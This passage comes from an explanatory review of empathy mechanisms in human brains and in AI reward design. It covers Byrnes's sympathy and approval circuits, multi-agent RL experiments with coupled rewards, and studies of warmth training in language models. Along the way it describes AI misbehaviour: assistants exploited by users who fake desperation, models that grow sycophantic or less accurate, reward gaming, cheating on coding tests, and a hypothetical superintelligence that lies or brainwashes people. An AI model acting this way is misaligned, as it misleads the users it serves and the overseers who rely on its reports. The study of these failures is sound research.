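| Decides that the sufferer is really fine | *p* rises, though nothing has improved |

People don't have to do these things deliberately, because thoughts that bring relief become habits. Dehumanisation is then partly a result of sympathy, since someone who felt nothing at a slave's suffering would have no need to stop seeing the slave as a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests they do so because they want to be seen as compassionate, because anxiety holds their attention, and because of other drives such as love.

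Stronger distress at another's suffering can make avoidance more likely. A reader of *Social drives 2* described feeling awful when a partner feels awful, without any urge to help. Byrnes compared this to litter in a park, where people may pick up a single piece but go elsewhere if the ground is covered in it. Similarly, the rats most stressed by a trapped cagemate were the slowest to free it.

The opposite mistake is to sympathise with something that has no welfare. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and, more controversially, the chatbot LaMDA, which the Google engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help.

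Sympathy can also lead to misguided help. People tend to give others what they would want themselves. They may help one person at another's expense, or make someone feel better now but leave them worse off later. Strong enough sympathy could lead someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing this, because they care what the other person would think of it.

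Finally, if someone's actions depend on how you seem to feel, you have a reason to fake your feelings. An AI assistant with Sympathy Reward would be vulnerable to any user who learned to sound desperate. The fraudster could pose as the frightened woman and plead with the assistant to read out her bank details.

Approval Reward has its own failures, including flattery, hiding problems and lying to spare people's feelings. Powerful people who enjoy approval surround themselves with flatterers, and the people around them flatter more because an important person's approval is especially rewarding.

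### How much evidence there is

Byrnes's confidence falls as the theory gets more specific. He calls the two-part brain, the person detectors, and the short-term predictors "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention. The circuit for compassion and spite is much more speculative, and he describes it as oversimplified at best.

No one has found the circuit in a brain. Byrnes guesses that the person flag is somewhere in the medial hypothalamus, and writes in a comment that the friend and enemy neurons are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". Researchers could look for the flag by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing which neurons it connects to. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would also help. The preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he revised in May 2026, still presents the theory as a sketch.

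Animal behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Rats free trapped rats of a familiar strain much more often than those of an unfamiliar one, which would fit a friend setting. But Byrnes points out that rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without any simulation. He also couldn't find evidence either way about whether rats go out of their way to spite rats they dislike.

The theory's flexibility is a bigger problem. When a reader of *Social drives 1* asked about envy towards friends, admiration for rivals and guilt that nobody else knows about, Byrnes had an answer for each. He now thinks envy, for example, is just frustration at being reminded of something one can't have, rather than a social instinct with its own circuit, as he had proposed in his earlier series. The reader couldn't tell whether the answers came from one consistent model, and suggested experiments such as measuring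 facial muscles while people think about a rival's good and bad sides. Byrnes doubted that these would be worth doing, because he could easily explain any result.

He is probably right about those experiments, since nobody knows exactly what a volunteer is thinking or which neurons produce a facial expression. But everyday experiences that seem to fit a theory don't support it if the theory could explain any result.

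A researcher could test the learning mechanism in software by building two simulated agents with the same circuit. The predictor would learn all the time in one agent, but only from the agent's own feelings in the other. If Byrnes is right, the agent that learns all the time should gradually stop reacting to others' pain, while the other should keep reacting. The test would show whether the mechanism is useful to an AI developer, but not whether brains work the same way.

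### Using the drives in AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published on 8 July 2026, Byrnes asks what would happen if someone built these drives into an AI system. He imagines that a team has already created a ruthless brain-like AGI and that other teams will have their own within two years. The first team asks him what reward function to write.

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two rewards for enemies. The programmer would do this by keeping *f* positive in the product. The system could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims, without wanting the bully to suffer. But the circuit detects other people's feelings using predictors trained on the system's own, so a system that has never felt spite might not recognise it in others. Byrnes suggests that it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training,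 or some other way to recognise the feeling.

One reader doubted that the friendly half can be separated from the hostile half and expected a more capable system to resist the separation, but gave no mechanism for this. Fixing *f* in code would stop the system from being rewarded for others' suffering, though it could still harm people who obstruct its other goals.

Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own. A powerful system that wants people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the system care about people's preferences and take pride in respecting them. The two rewards would need the right balance, and he doesn't know what it is.

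The notes discuss several other ways the plan could fail:

- **The wrong beneficiaries.** The system might be indifferent to humans or waste resources on teddy bears. Byrnes would use ordinary face and speech detectors to direct its sympathy towards people. A reader added that sympathy could also fade with distance, so that a system cared a great deal about one country and very little about the rest.
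- **No fear of being caught.** Approval may keep people honest only because others might find them out. A superintelligent system could lie without any such risk, or brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes's answer is that pride doesn't always need an audience. Some people try to live up to a cartoon character, whom nobody can brainwash. He thinks motives like this could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the designers get the set-up right.
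- **Updating.** If the system keeps learning from labels for good and bad, it may find situations where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will change until the old labels no longer fit. Byrnes hasn't found a way out of this.

The updating problem affects the circuit directly because the circuit works by controlling when a predictor learns. Pausing learning keeps the system from unlearning sympathy, but it also prevents the system from correcting sympathy that has come to respond to the wrong thing.

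To build the circuit, programmers would need to identify the system's concepts for human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the system watch many videos of people and then searching its network for these concepts. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude suggest that this search is feasible in a language model, though Byrnes has a different kind of system in mind. Programmers could also use videos to train Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require live conversations in which people respond to what the system has done. The programmers could choose whose approval counts.

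The motive that Byrnes now favours most is a desire to find and tell the truth, which isn't a form of empathy. He would like a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that enjoys resolving its own confusion, takes pride in honesty, and tells people what it has worked out even if they don't want to hear it. It would help work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and its human-like social drives would give it roughly the right idea of what people care about. A helper that only wanted approval might reassure the woman that her payment had gone through, while this AGI would insist that the notice was a fraud. Byrnes says that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

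Readers questioned this plan too. One asked whether people who seem to love the truth are really seeking status, in which case copying them would copy that motive as well. Byrnes replied that people sometimes defend a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Another reader preferred making AI systems risk-averse, so that they would choose a small, certain payment for cooperating over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes objected that such payments mean little to a system that can earn its own money, and that a cautious system might give pleasing advice because honest advice could be rejected. They didn't reach agreement.

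In an earlier reply to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he said he hoped he hadn't implied that Approval Reward would definitely solve alignment.

### Maternal instincts and built-in empathy

Two of the best-known AI researchers have called for something similar in much less detail. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that humans won't be able to keep superintelligent AI subservient (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He wants developers to give AI maternal instincts instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said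 (Fortune, 2025).

Hinton is asking for empathic concern strong enough to outweigh the AI's drive for more control. One advantage of his proposal is that a mother's care doesn't depend on her child being able to punish her. But these reports describe no mechanism for such care beyond the fact that evolution produced one in mothers.

The comparison with a mother and baby also has problems. A baby influences its mother largely by displaying emotion through crying, and she may respond partly to end her own distress. She also overrides her child's wishes when she thinks she knows better. Adults might not want a superintelligence to override their wishes like this, which would be close to the misguided help that worries Byrnes.

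Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him describing systems built so that they can only pursue objectives humans give them, subject to guardrails. The Decoder reports that the main guardrails would be subservience and empathy, which he compared to animals' built-in drives. LeCun therefore keeps the human control that Hinton considers unworkable.

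LeCun's earlier paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a mechanism in more detail. Byrnes quotes it in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The system would have a fixed module that assigns a cost to each situation, and would plan to keep the total cost low over the long run. Designers could build drives into this module, including one that lowers the cost "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy".

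This is close to Sympathy Reward with *f* fixed at a positive value, and it has similar weaknesses. The system could lower its cost by making people look happy, or by staying near people who already are. It would also need some way to recognise joy, the problem Byrnes's circuit is supposed to solve. The two guardrails also might not protect the woman with the debt notice. A subservient assistant would help her pay because she asked, and an assistant that responds to visible joy would be rewarded by her relief.

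People have continued to call for AI that cares. Ilya Sutskever did so in November 2025, but he too said he didn't know how evolution had built social desires. Byrnes's 2026 notes are more specific than any of these proposals about what a programmer would have to build. Byrnes also discusses the suggestion that AI needs to love humanity. He suspects this may be sentimental, but says it makes little practical difference, because he expects love to require much the same engineering as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

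## Rewards that count another agent's welfare

A designer who writes the reward function can also make another agent's welfare matter without any social instinct, by adding it as a term:

total reward = own reward + *w* × estimate of the other's reward

The weight *w* works the same way as in the debt example. Some researchers write the sum as (1 − λ) × own + λ × other's. This leads to the same choices when *w* = λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to *w* = 1. Weights can also be negative. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a scale from −1, for an agent that values harming others as much as its own welfare, to 1, for an agent that values everyone equally.

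The designer can choose the weight, but the estimate is harder to get because an agent's reward is internal and others can't normally see it. Many of the failures below come from a wrong estimate rather than a low weight.

### The food-sharing experiments

Yoshida and Man built simulated agents that have to keep an internal energy level near a set point, much as an animal regulates its blood sugar. An agent's drive, *D*, measures how far it is from that point. Its reward at each step is the fall in drive, multiplied by a constant β:

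reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after)

Their simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with probability 0.1 at each step. At each step, the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

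Low energy gives a drive of about 3.00 and high energy a drive of about 0.05. When the researchers coupled the two agents, they replaced the possessor's drive with

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

They compared four conditions, with 20 training runs each.

| Condition | Possessor observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the possessor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
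| "Cognitive empathy" | Yes | No |
| "Affective empathy" | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

Both agents lasted long only in the two coupled conditions. In the other two, the possessor rarely passed food, and episodes didn't get longer with training.

This follows from the formula. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the coupled drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. A full possessor that passes its food also skips a meal, which brings a 10% risk of going hungry and so raises its own drive by 0.29 on average. Over a single step, passing is worthwhile at any coupling weight above 0.1. Without coupling, the possessor takes on the risk of hunger and gets no benefit from feeding its partner.

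The possessor that was coupled but couldn't observe its partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The partner's hunger affected the possessor's reward during training, but the possessor couldn't use that hunger as an input when choosing an action. It could therefore learn that passing food increased its reward on average, but couldn't learn to recognize when it would. A possessor with both coupling and observation passed food more often when its partner's energy was low.

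The same pattern appeared when the agents had to move. In a grid with five positions, the possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. Energy was now a continuous number with a set point of 0, so overfeeding the partner also moved it away from the set point. When the possessor couldn't observe its partner, it fed the partner at many different energy levels, and the partner's drive varied widely.

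### Reading the partner's face

In these experiments, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man then had the possessor infer it instead. Each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, computed from its energy by a fixed network that both agents shared. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then used the decoder on its partner's expression.

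The table shows the average number of steps the agents survived in the grid with a trained decoder and with one that still had its random starting weights.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observes the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, observes the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
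| Coupled, observes the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never gets food lasts about 333 steps, since it uses 0.003 units of energy per step and the episode ends when its energy reaches −1. The possessors that only observed their partners therefore seem to have given them almost no food.

Training the decoder more than doubled survival when the possessor was coupled and could also observe. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected the untrained decoder to help, and it didn't in the simpler food-sharing task. They suspect continuous energy levels explain the difference. A random decoder still gives different outputs for different energies, so in some runs its output may happen to be best when the partner is reasonably well fed. The wide confidence intervals (1,628 ± 795 for coupling alone) would fit this.

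### Did the setup decide the result?

The observing possessor's reward depended only on its own energy. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), points out that eating is always the best choice under such a reward. The possessor's indifference was therefore predictable without running the simulation. The experiment illustrates the argument that prediction gives no motive to help, but it is hardly independent evidence for it.

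In the food-sharing task, the possessor has no selfish reason to share, even though the episode ends when the partner starves and the possessor can't earn anything after that. The possessor earns reward only when its drive falls. If it eats at every step, it stays full, so it earns zero per step whether the episode lasts ten steps or 2,000.

In the grid, the possessor loses some reward as it gets hungry and regains it by eating. Discounting makes the later gain count slightly less than the earlier loss, so for a possessor at its set point, the discounted total of future rewards is slightly negative. The partner's death is also far in the future, and with the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, an event 300 steps ahead counts for only about 5% of its undiscounted value.

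If the possessor had earned a point for every step of the episode, it would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner, and observing the partner might have been enough to make it help. The finding that only coupled agents help therefore applies to agents with the kind of reward used in the experiment, not to agents in general.

In a third, more informative environment, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. A selfish agent might benefit from keeping a potential rescuer alive, yet uncoupled agents didn't learn to help. But accidents happened only about once in 2,000 steps, so the benefit may have been too remote for the agents to learn from.

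Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a much simpler agent and let the episode continue after the partner's death. In a one-step task where the agent had an energy of 0.55 and its partner 0.20, an exact calculation showed that the agent would switch from eating the food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91. In a longer task, the coupled agent fetched food, carried it down a corridor and passed it on at the ninth step. An agent that could access its partner's state but had no coupling ate the food itself.

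Helping also stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a wrong value for the partner's energy. He points out that the result for observation follows from the design, in which information about the partner can affect the agent's choices only through the coupling.

Coupling didn't guarantee help, either. In the corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the agent to help when living and moving used little energy. When they used more, the agent didn't help at any weight Sanyal tried, up to 1.

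Albarracin and colleagues used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to separate the effect of predicting another agent from the effect of valuing its payoffs. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of agents that learned to predict each other but gave each other's payoffs no weight almost never cooperated. In pairs with the same predictive ability that gave each other's payoffs a weight of λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

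Prediction can still increase cooperation when cooperating benefits the agent itself. An agent with λ = 0.3 played against a partner that copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95% of the time when it also considered the next round.

### Is coupling contagion or concern?

In Yoshida and Man's coupled agents, a fall in the partner's energy changes the possessor's reward, but not the possessor's own energy or its reading of that energy. The reward is the possessor's own fall in drive plus half the partner's, which is the weighted sum at the start of this section. This is the formula for concern, although Yoshida and Man describe the agents as feeling what others feel, which suggests contagion.

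Sanyal's agent comes closer to contagion. It adds its partner's shortfall to its own before computing the internal signals that stand in for mood and arousal. The planner then searches only for actions that improve the agent's own predicted state. Sanyal deliberately chose this design instead of adding a separate term for the partner's welfare to the planner's score.

These experiments can't show whether the difference matters, because the agents had no way to escape the signal. An experiment following Batson's method could give the possessor a curtain to draw in front of its partner. If the reward depends on the partner's true energy, only food will lower the drive. If it depends on a decoded expression, hiding the partner's face might lower the drive with less effort than a trip down the grid. The possessor would then learn to draw the curtain, as a person in personal distress might.

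Coupling therefore resembles concern in giving weight to the partner's state, but whether the agent pursues the partner's welfare or its own relief depends on where its estimate of that state comes from.

Even with a perfect estimate, the possessor's concern would be narrow. Its partner in the grid is trapped, and the possessor's reward would not lead it to open the door if it could.

### Using one's own values as a guide

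Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to get an estimate without access to the other's internal state. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the total future reward of each available action. Their version, Empathic DQN, also imagines the agent and the other swapping places, and uses the agent's own network to judge the result. It then trains a second network towards

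β × own value + (1 − β) × value of being in the other's place

Here β stands for selfishness, and an agent with β = 1 is an ordinary Q-learner.

In one test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random, and either could harm the other in a collision. The robot earned one point for each step it survived. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which helped them survive because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. They split the batteries most equally at β = 0.5.

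The method works only to the extent that the other agent wants the same things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. They call this the limit of the golden rule and suggest that an agent may need to learn what others want for themselves.

A higher weight makes this mistake worse. Suppose the time spent plugging in the cat reduces the robot's own reward by 0.5, and the robot estimates that the cat will gain 1. With *w* = 0.2, the robot leaves the cat alone, since 0.2 − 0.5 is negative. With *w* = 1, it expects a net gain of 0.5 and tries to plug in the cat.

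*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports another weakness of Empathic DQN. The test used a grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent usually rescued the person when the vat was close to its route, but did poorly when the rescue required a detour.

Their own agent learns how well it could pursue randomly generated rewards from different positions, then uses this to judge the trapped person's situation. The agent can get stuck in a vat itself, so it has experience of how bad that is. In one layout that required a detour, it rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes, while an agent without the empathy term never did. This approach seems to depend less on shared tastes, because being trapped is bad for almost any goal.

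The agent also had a penalty for damaging the environment. In the simplest layout, with nobody trapped, the penalty kept about 99% of the vats intact. In the layouts with a trapped person, it had little effect on how many stayed intact.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that both agents value the same things. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. Similarly, the system learns from the other agent's actions how to alter the scene so that its own network would choose the same action. For example, if the other agent heads for blue pellets, the system may recolour them to match the pellets it values itself. It then infers the other agent's reward from the altered scene.

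When only the learning agent could let the other agent out of a locked area, a selfish learner opened the door in 44% of games, while the two versions of EMOTE opened it in 99% and 83%. When the door blocked only one of the other agent's pellets, the selfish learner opened it in 9% of games and EMOTE in about 40%. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy fails if the other agent's goals are more complex or entirely different. Many of a person's goals would have no counterpart in an AI system's reward.

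*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) returns to judging others by one's own values. Each agent trains a reward model on its own experience and applies it to what the others do. In one game, reaching an open door is worth ten points, but several agents must each give up a point to hold it open. Ordinary learners never held it open. Agents that had learned the door's worth from their own exits could recognise its value to others, and the best versions reached the highest possible group score.

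This is a deliberate form of the spillover that Millidge described. Byrnes objected that learning would remove the spillover, but here the reward model learns only from the agent's own rewards, so watching others never corrects it.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents with different values by making an apple worth two points to two of the five agents and one point to the rest. The agents still cooperated, although they misjudged what apples were worth to some of the others. All of them wanted apples, however, so their values differed much less than those of a robot and a cat.

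### Penalising inequality

Some designs reward fairness rather than the other's welfare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from economics. For two agents, it is

own reward − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

With more than two agents, each penalty is an average over all the other agents. Hughes and colleagues loosely describe α as envy and β as guilt. They gave every agent a running total of each agent's recent rewards, so no agent had to estimate the others' rewards.

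The experiments tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. Guilt increased cooperation in this game, but envy did not. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Envy was more effective in this game, even when only one of the five agents had it, because envious agents fined those who took too much.

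Neither penalty is the same as concern. Suppose an agent has 4 points, the other has 10, and α is 0.5. The agent's total is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. If it destroys 6 of the other's points at no cost to itself, its total rises to 4. The guilt penalty can also lead to waste, because an agent that is ahead can reduce it by throwing away some of its own points.

Mohamed and colleagues found that envy led to very poor results in their version of Harvest, where an agent could pay one point to take 50 from another. The group of inequity-averse agents with access to everyone's true rewards had an average combined score of −1,935. These agents tended either to stop harvesting almost completely or to fire at one another.

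Simply adding up welfare ignores how it is distributed. In one version of Cleanup, agents that valued the others' average reward and knew its true value produced the most apples, about 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The total is the same whoever eats the apples, so the group had no reason to take turns.

The inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards produced about 12% fewer apples, but each collected roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. They also included the rewards each agent could expect to earn soon, so an agent that had just finished cleaning didn't count as poor. When the agents could see only part of the map, this forecast became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

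### A kindness objective for language models

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, applies the idea to conversation. He defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward:

maximise the expected value of *R*(target's next action, given the target's next situation)

where *R* is the target's reward function. A language model can't see this function, so Hewson proposes using its own instead:

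1. The model writes a reply to the user.
2. It predicts the user's next message.
3. The names in the conversation are swapped, so that the user's message appears to be the model's.
4. The model's own reward function scores that message, and training uses the score to adjust the model.

Hewson reports no experiments. He acknowledges that the model would treat people as if they shared its goals, and that a user might ask it to be unkind to someone outside the conversation.

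Another problem is that part of the score comes from a reward function trained to rate an assistant's replies. A message can read like a good reply even if the person who wrote it is doing badly. As with a reward for calmer messages, the model could score well even if the woman had paid the fraudster.

A companion paper, *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024), extends the objective to the future rewards of everyone the model knows of. It also separates the part of the model that predicts people from the part that acts, so that rewards don't bias the predictions. This paper has no experiments either, and it leaves open how to infer what other people value.

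Counting everyone would partly solve the problem of third parties, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the woman. If the fraudster is among the people counted, he gains the 500 euros she loses, so the sum of their money doesn't change. To protect her, the model would need either a rule against fraud or some basis for estimating that the loss hurts her more than the gain helps him.

### Concern that others can exploit

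Albarracin and colleagues found that a fixed weight can make an agent easy to exploit. Their agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. It earned 0 points per round while the partner earned 5, although it predicted the partner's moves almost perfectly.

The agent wasn't making a mistake by its own standards. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

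| Partner's move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 5λ | 1 | λ > 0.2 |
| Cooperates | 3 | 5(1 − λ) | λ > 0.4 |

An agent that looks only at the current round needs less concern to cooperate with an exploiter than with a cooperator. By cooperating, it gives up one point to give an exploiter four, but gives up two to give a cooperator three. An agent with λ = 0.3 would cooperate with someone who always defects and defect against someone who always cooperates.

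Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight on a partner's welfare depend on how much the partner seems to care in return, but they haven't built this. Such a weight would protect an assistant from a fraudster who pleads for help. It could also make the assistant care less about a user who is too frightened to be considerate, so the weight would have to depend on whether someone is exploiting the assistant, not just on whether they seem to care in return.

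## Training language models to show care

Developers of chat assistants score each assistant's replies and train it to produce ones that score highly. They don't usually write a formula with a term for the user's welfare.

### What the score rewards

In the usual procedure, the model writes several replies to the same message, and a person, or another language model with written criteria, scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make replies like those that scored above average more likely. If four replies to the woman with the debt notice score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6. Training makes replies like the first more likely and replies like the last two less likely, with little effect on replies like the second.

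It makes no difference to this procedure why a reply scored well. A score for "care" could track at least three things.

| What the score tracks | A reply that would do well | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the user's feeling correctly | "You're frightened that someone will turn up on Friday." | Perspective-taking |
| Sounding warm | "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful. I'm right here with you." | None: this is an outward sign that people take for concern |
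| Acting for the user's longer-run good | "Don't pay yet. Ring the company on the number from an old bill." | Empathic concern, or at least the conduct it would produce |

The user's long-term good is the hardest part of care to score, because most of it depends on what happens after the conversation ends. Raters who read a reply about money, for example, can't check the user's bank balance a week later.

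Training a language model on users' preferences can reward flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which people preferred flattering chatbots to more candid ones, even when the flattering ones gave them bad advice. Those who took personal advice from a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less likely to apologise.

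### Rewarding a better mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human rater with a simulated user. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the person would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the conversation was the final score divided by 100. The researchers instructed the model in training to improve the mood of its friend, the simulated user, or bring the two of them closer.

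After training on 500 scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 79.2 on a test of emotional support, up from 13.3 and about level with GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that left the simulated user with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which the training scenarios didn't cover, the model's average score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

The score of 79.2 came from a version that had to write out its reasoning before each reply. A version without this step scored 61.7, and models without it tended to settle on stock phrases like "You're not alone". A stock phrase can't address a hidden intention, so the emotion score probably rewards some perspective-taking as well as a pleasant tone.

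DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in the test by default, so the model may partly have learned to give responses that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning steps. These steps make the score easier to inspect but don't ensure that it matches how a real person would react. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

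A bigger problem is that scoring ends with the conversation, after at most ten turns. As with a reward for calmer messages, the model could earn a high score if a simulated version of the woman with the debt notice paid and felt relieved. Wang and colleagues also found that training moved the model away from offering solutions and towards a more empathetic style. People may want that style after a break-up, but the woman needs someone to stop the payment.

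A developer could let the simulation run for another week, so that the simulated woman finds out where her money went, before asking how she feels. The reward would still depend on the simulator's prediction of how things turn out, but the model could no longer earn it just because she felt relieved over a mistake.

### What happens when models learn to sound warm

Training for warmth alone can make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Because this definition concerns users' impressions, a model can be warm in this sense without having any goal that involves the user.

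Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, using no scores in training. In their 2025 preprint, they report a dataset of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages.

They then tested the original and warm models on questions with checkable answers, 500 from each of three sets and 125 from a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

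| Questions | Average rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points overall, from original rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, but on plain questions the average rise was below 9 points in every set.

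The warm models did worst with the users who most needed a reliable answer. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The woman with the debt notice belongs to this last group, since she is both upset and wrong about the debt.

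The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives an example in its summary of the study. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax. A warm model might instead call coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

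The most useful check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. So fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates, though the researchers note that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

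The rewriting was meant to preserve each reply's content, so the models probably didn't learn their errors from the examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted that models trained on warm wording would pick up other habits too, because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training selects a character from the many in human text, in this case apparently one who would rather agree with a sad friend than correct them.

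These results don't rule out a model that is both kind and accurate. The researchers trained the models for a warm style but not for accuracy. A developer could also score accuracy, or reward replies that gently correct a sad user. But a developer who trains only for warmth and assumes that concern will follow may get a model that is worse at looking after people.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

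In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried scoring replies by what they do for people. They chose fifteen traits and twelve subject areas, including health, law and engineering. They had a language model write realistic conversations in which showing a particular trait would be difficult, for example because of time pressure or competing interests. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good reply.

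These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data only. The researchers trained on all fifteen traits but directly scored only seven, using conversations that neither model had seen.

| Trait | What a good reply does | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claims no more than the evidence supports | 0.37 | 0.54 |
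| Metacognitive transparency | Makes assumptions and doubts visible | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Corrigibility | Accepts correction, oversight and shutdown | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spots hazards early and prefers reversible steps | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Helps protect the weaker party's safety and freedom to act | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Resists decisions based on prestige or dominance | 0.52 | 0.75 |
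| Universalizable fairness | Applies standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The trait-trained model gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across 53 other evaluations, which covered topics such as deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical advice. It did better on 44 of them, with statistically significant gains on 30, and did significantly worse on three.

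Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model in which the special 5% consisted only of health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

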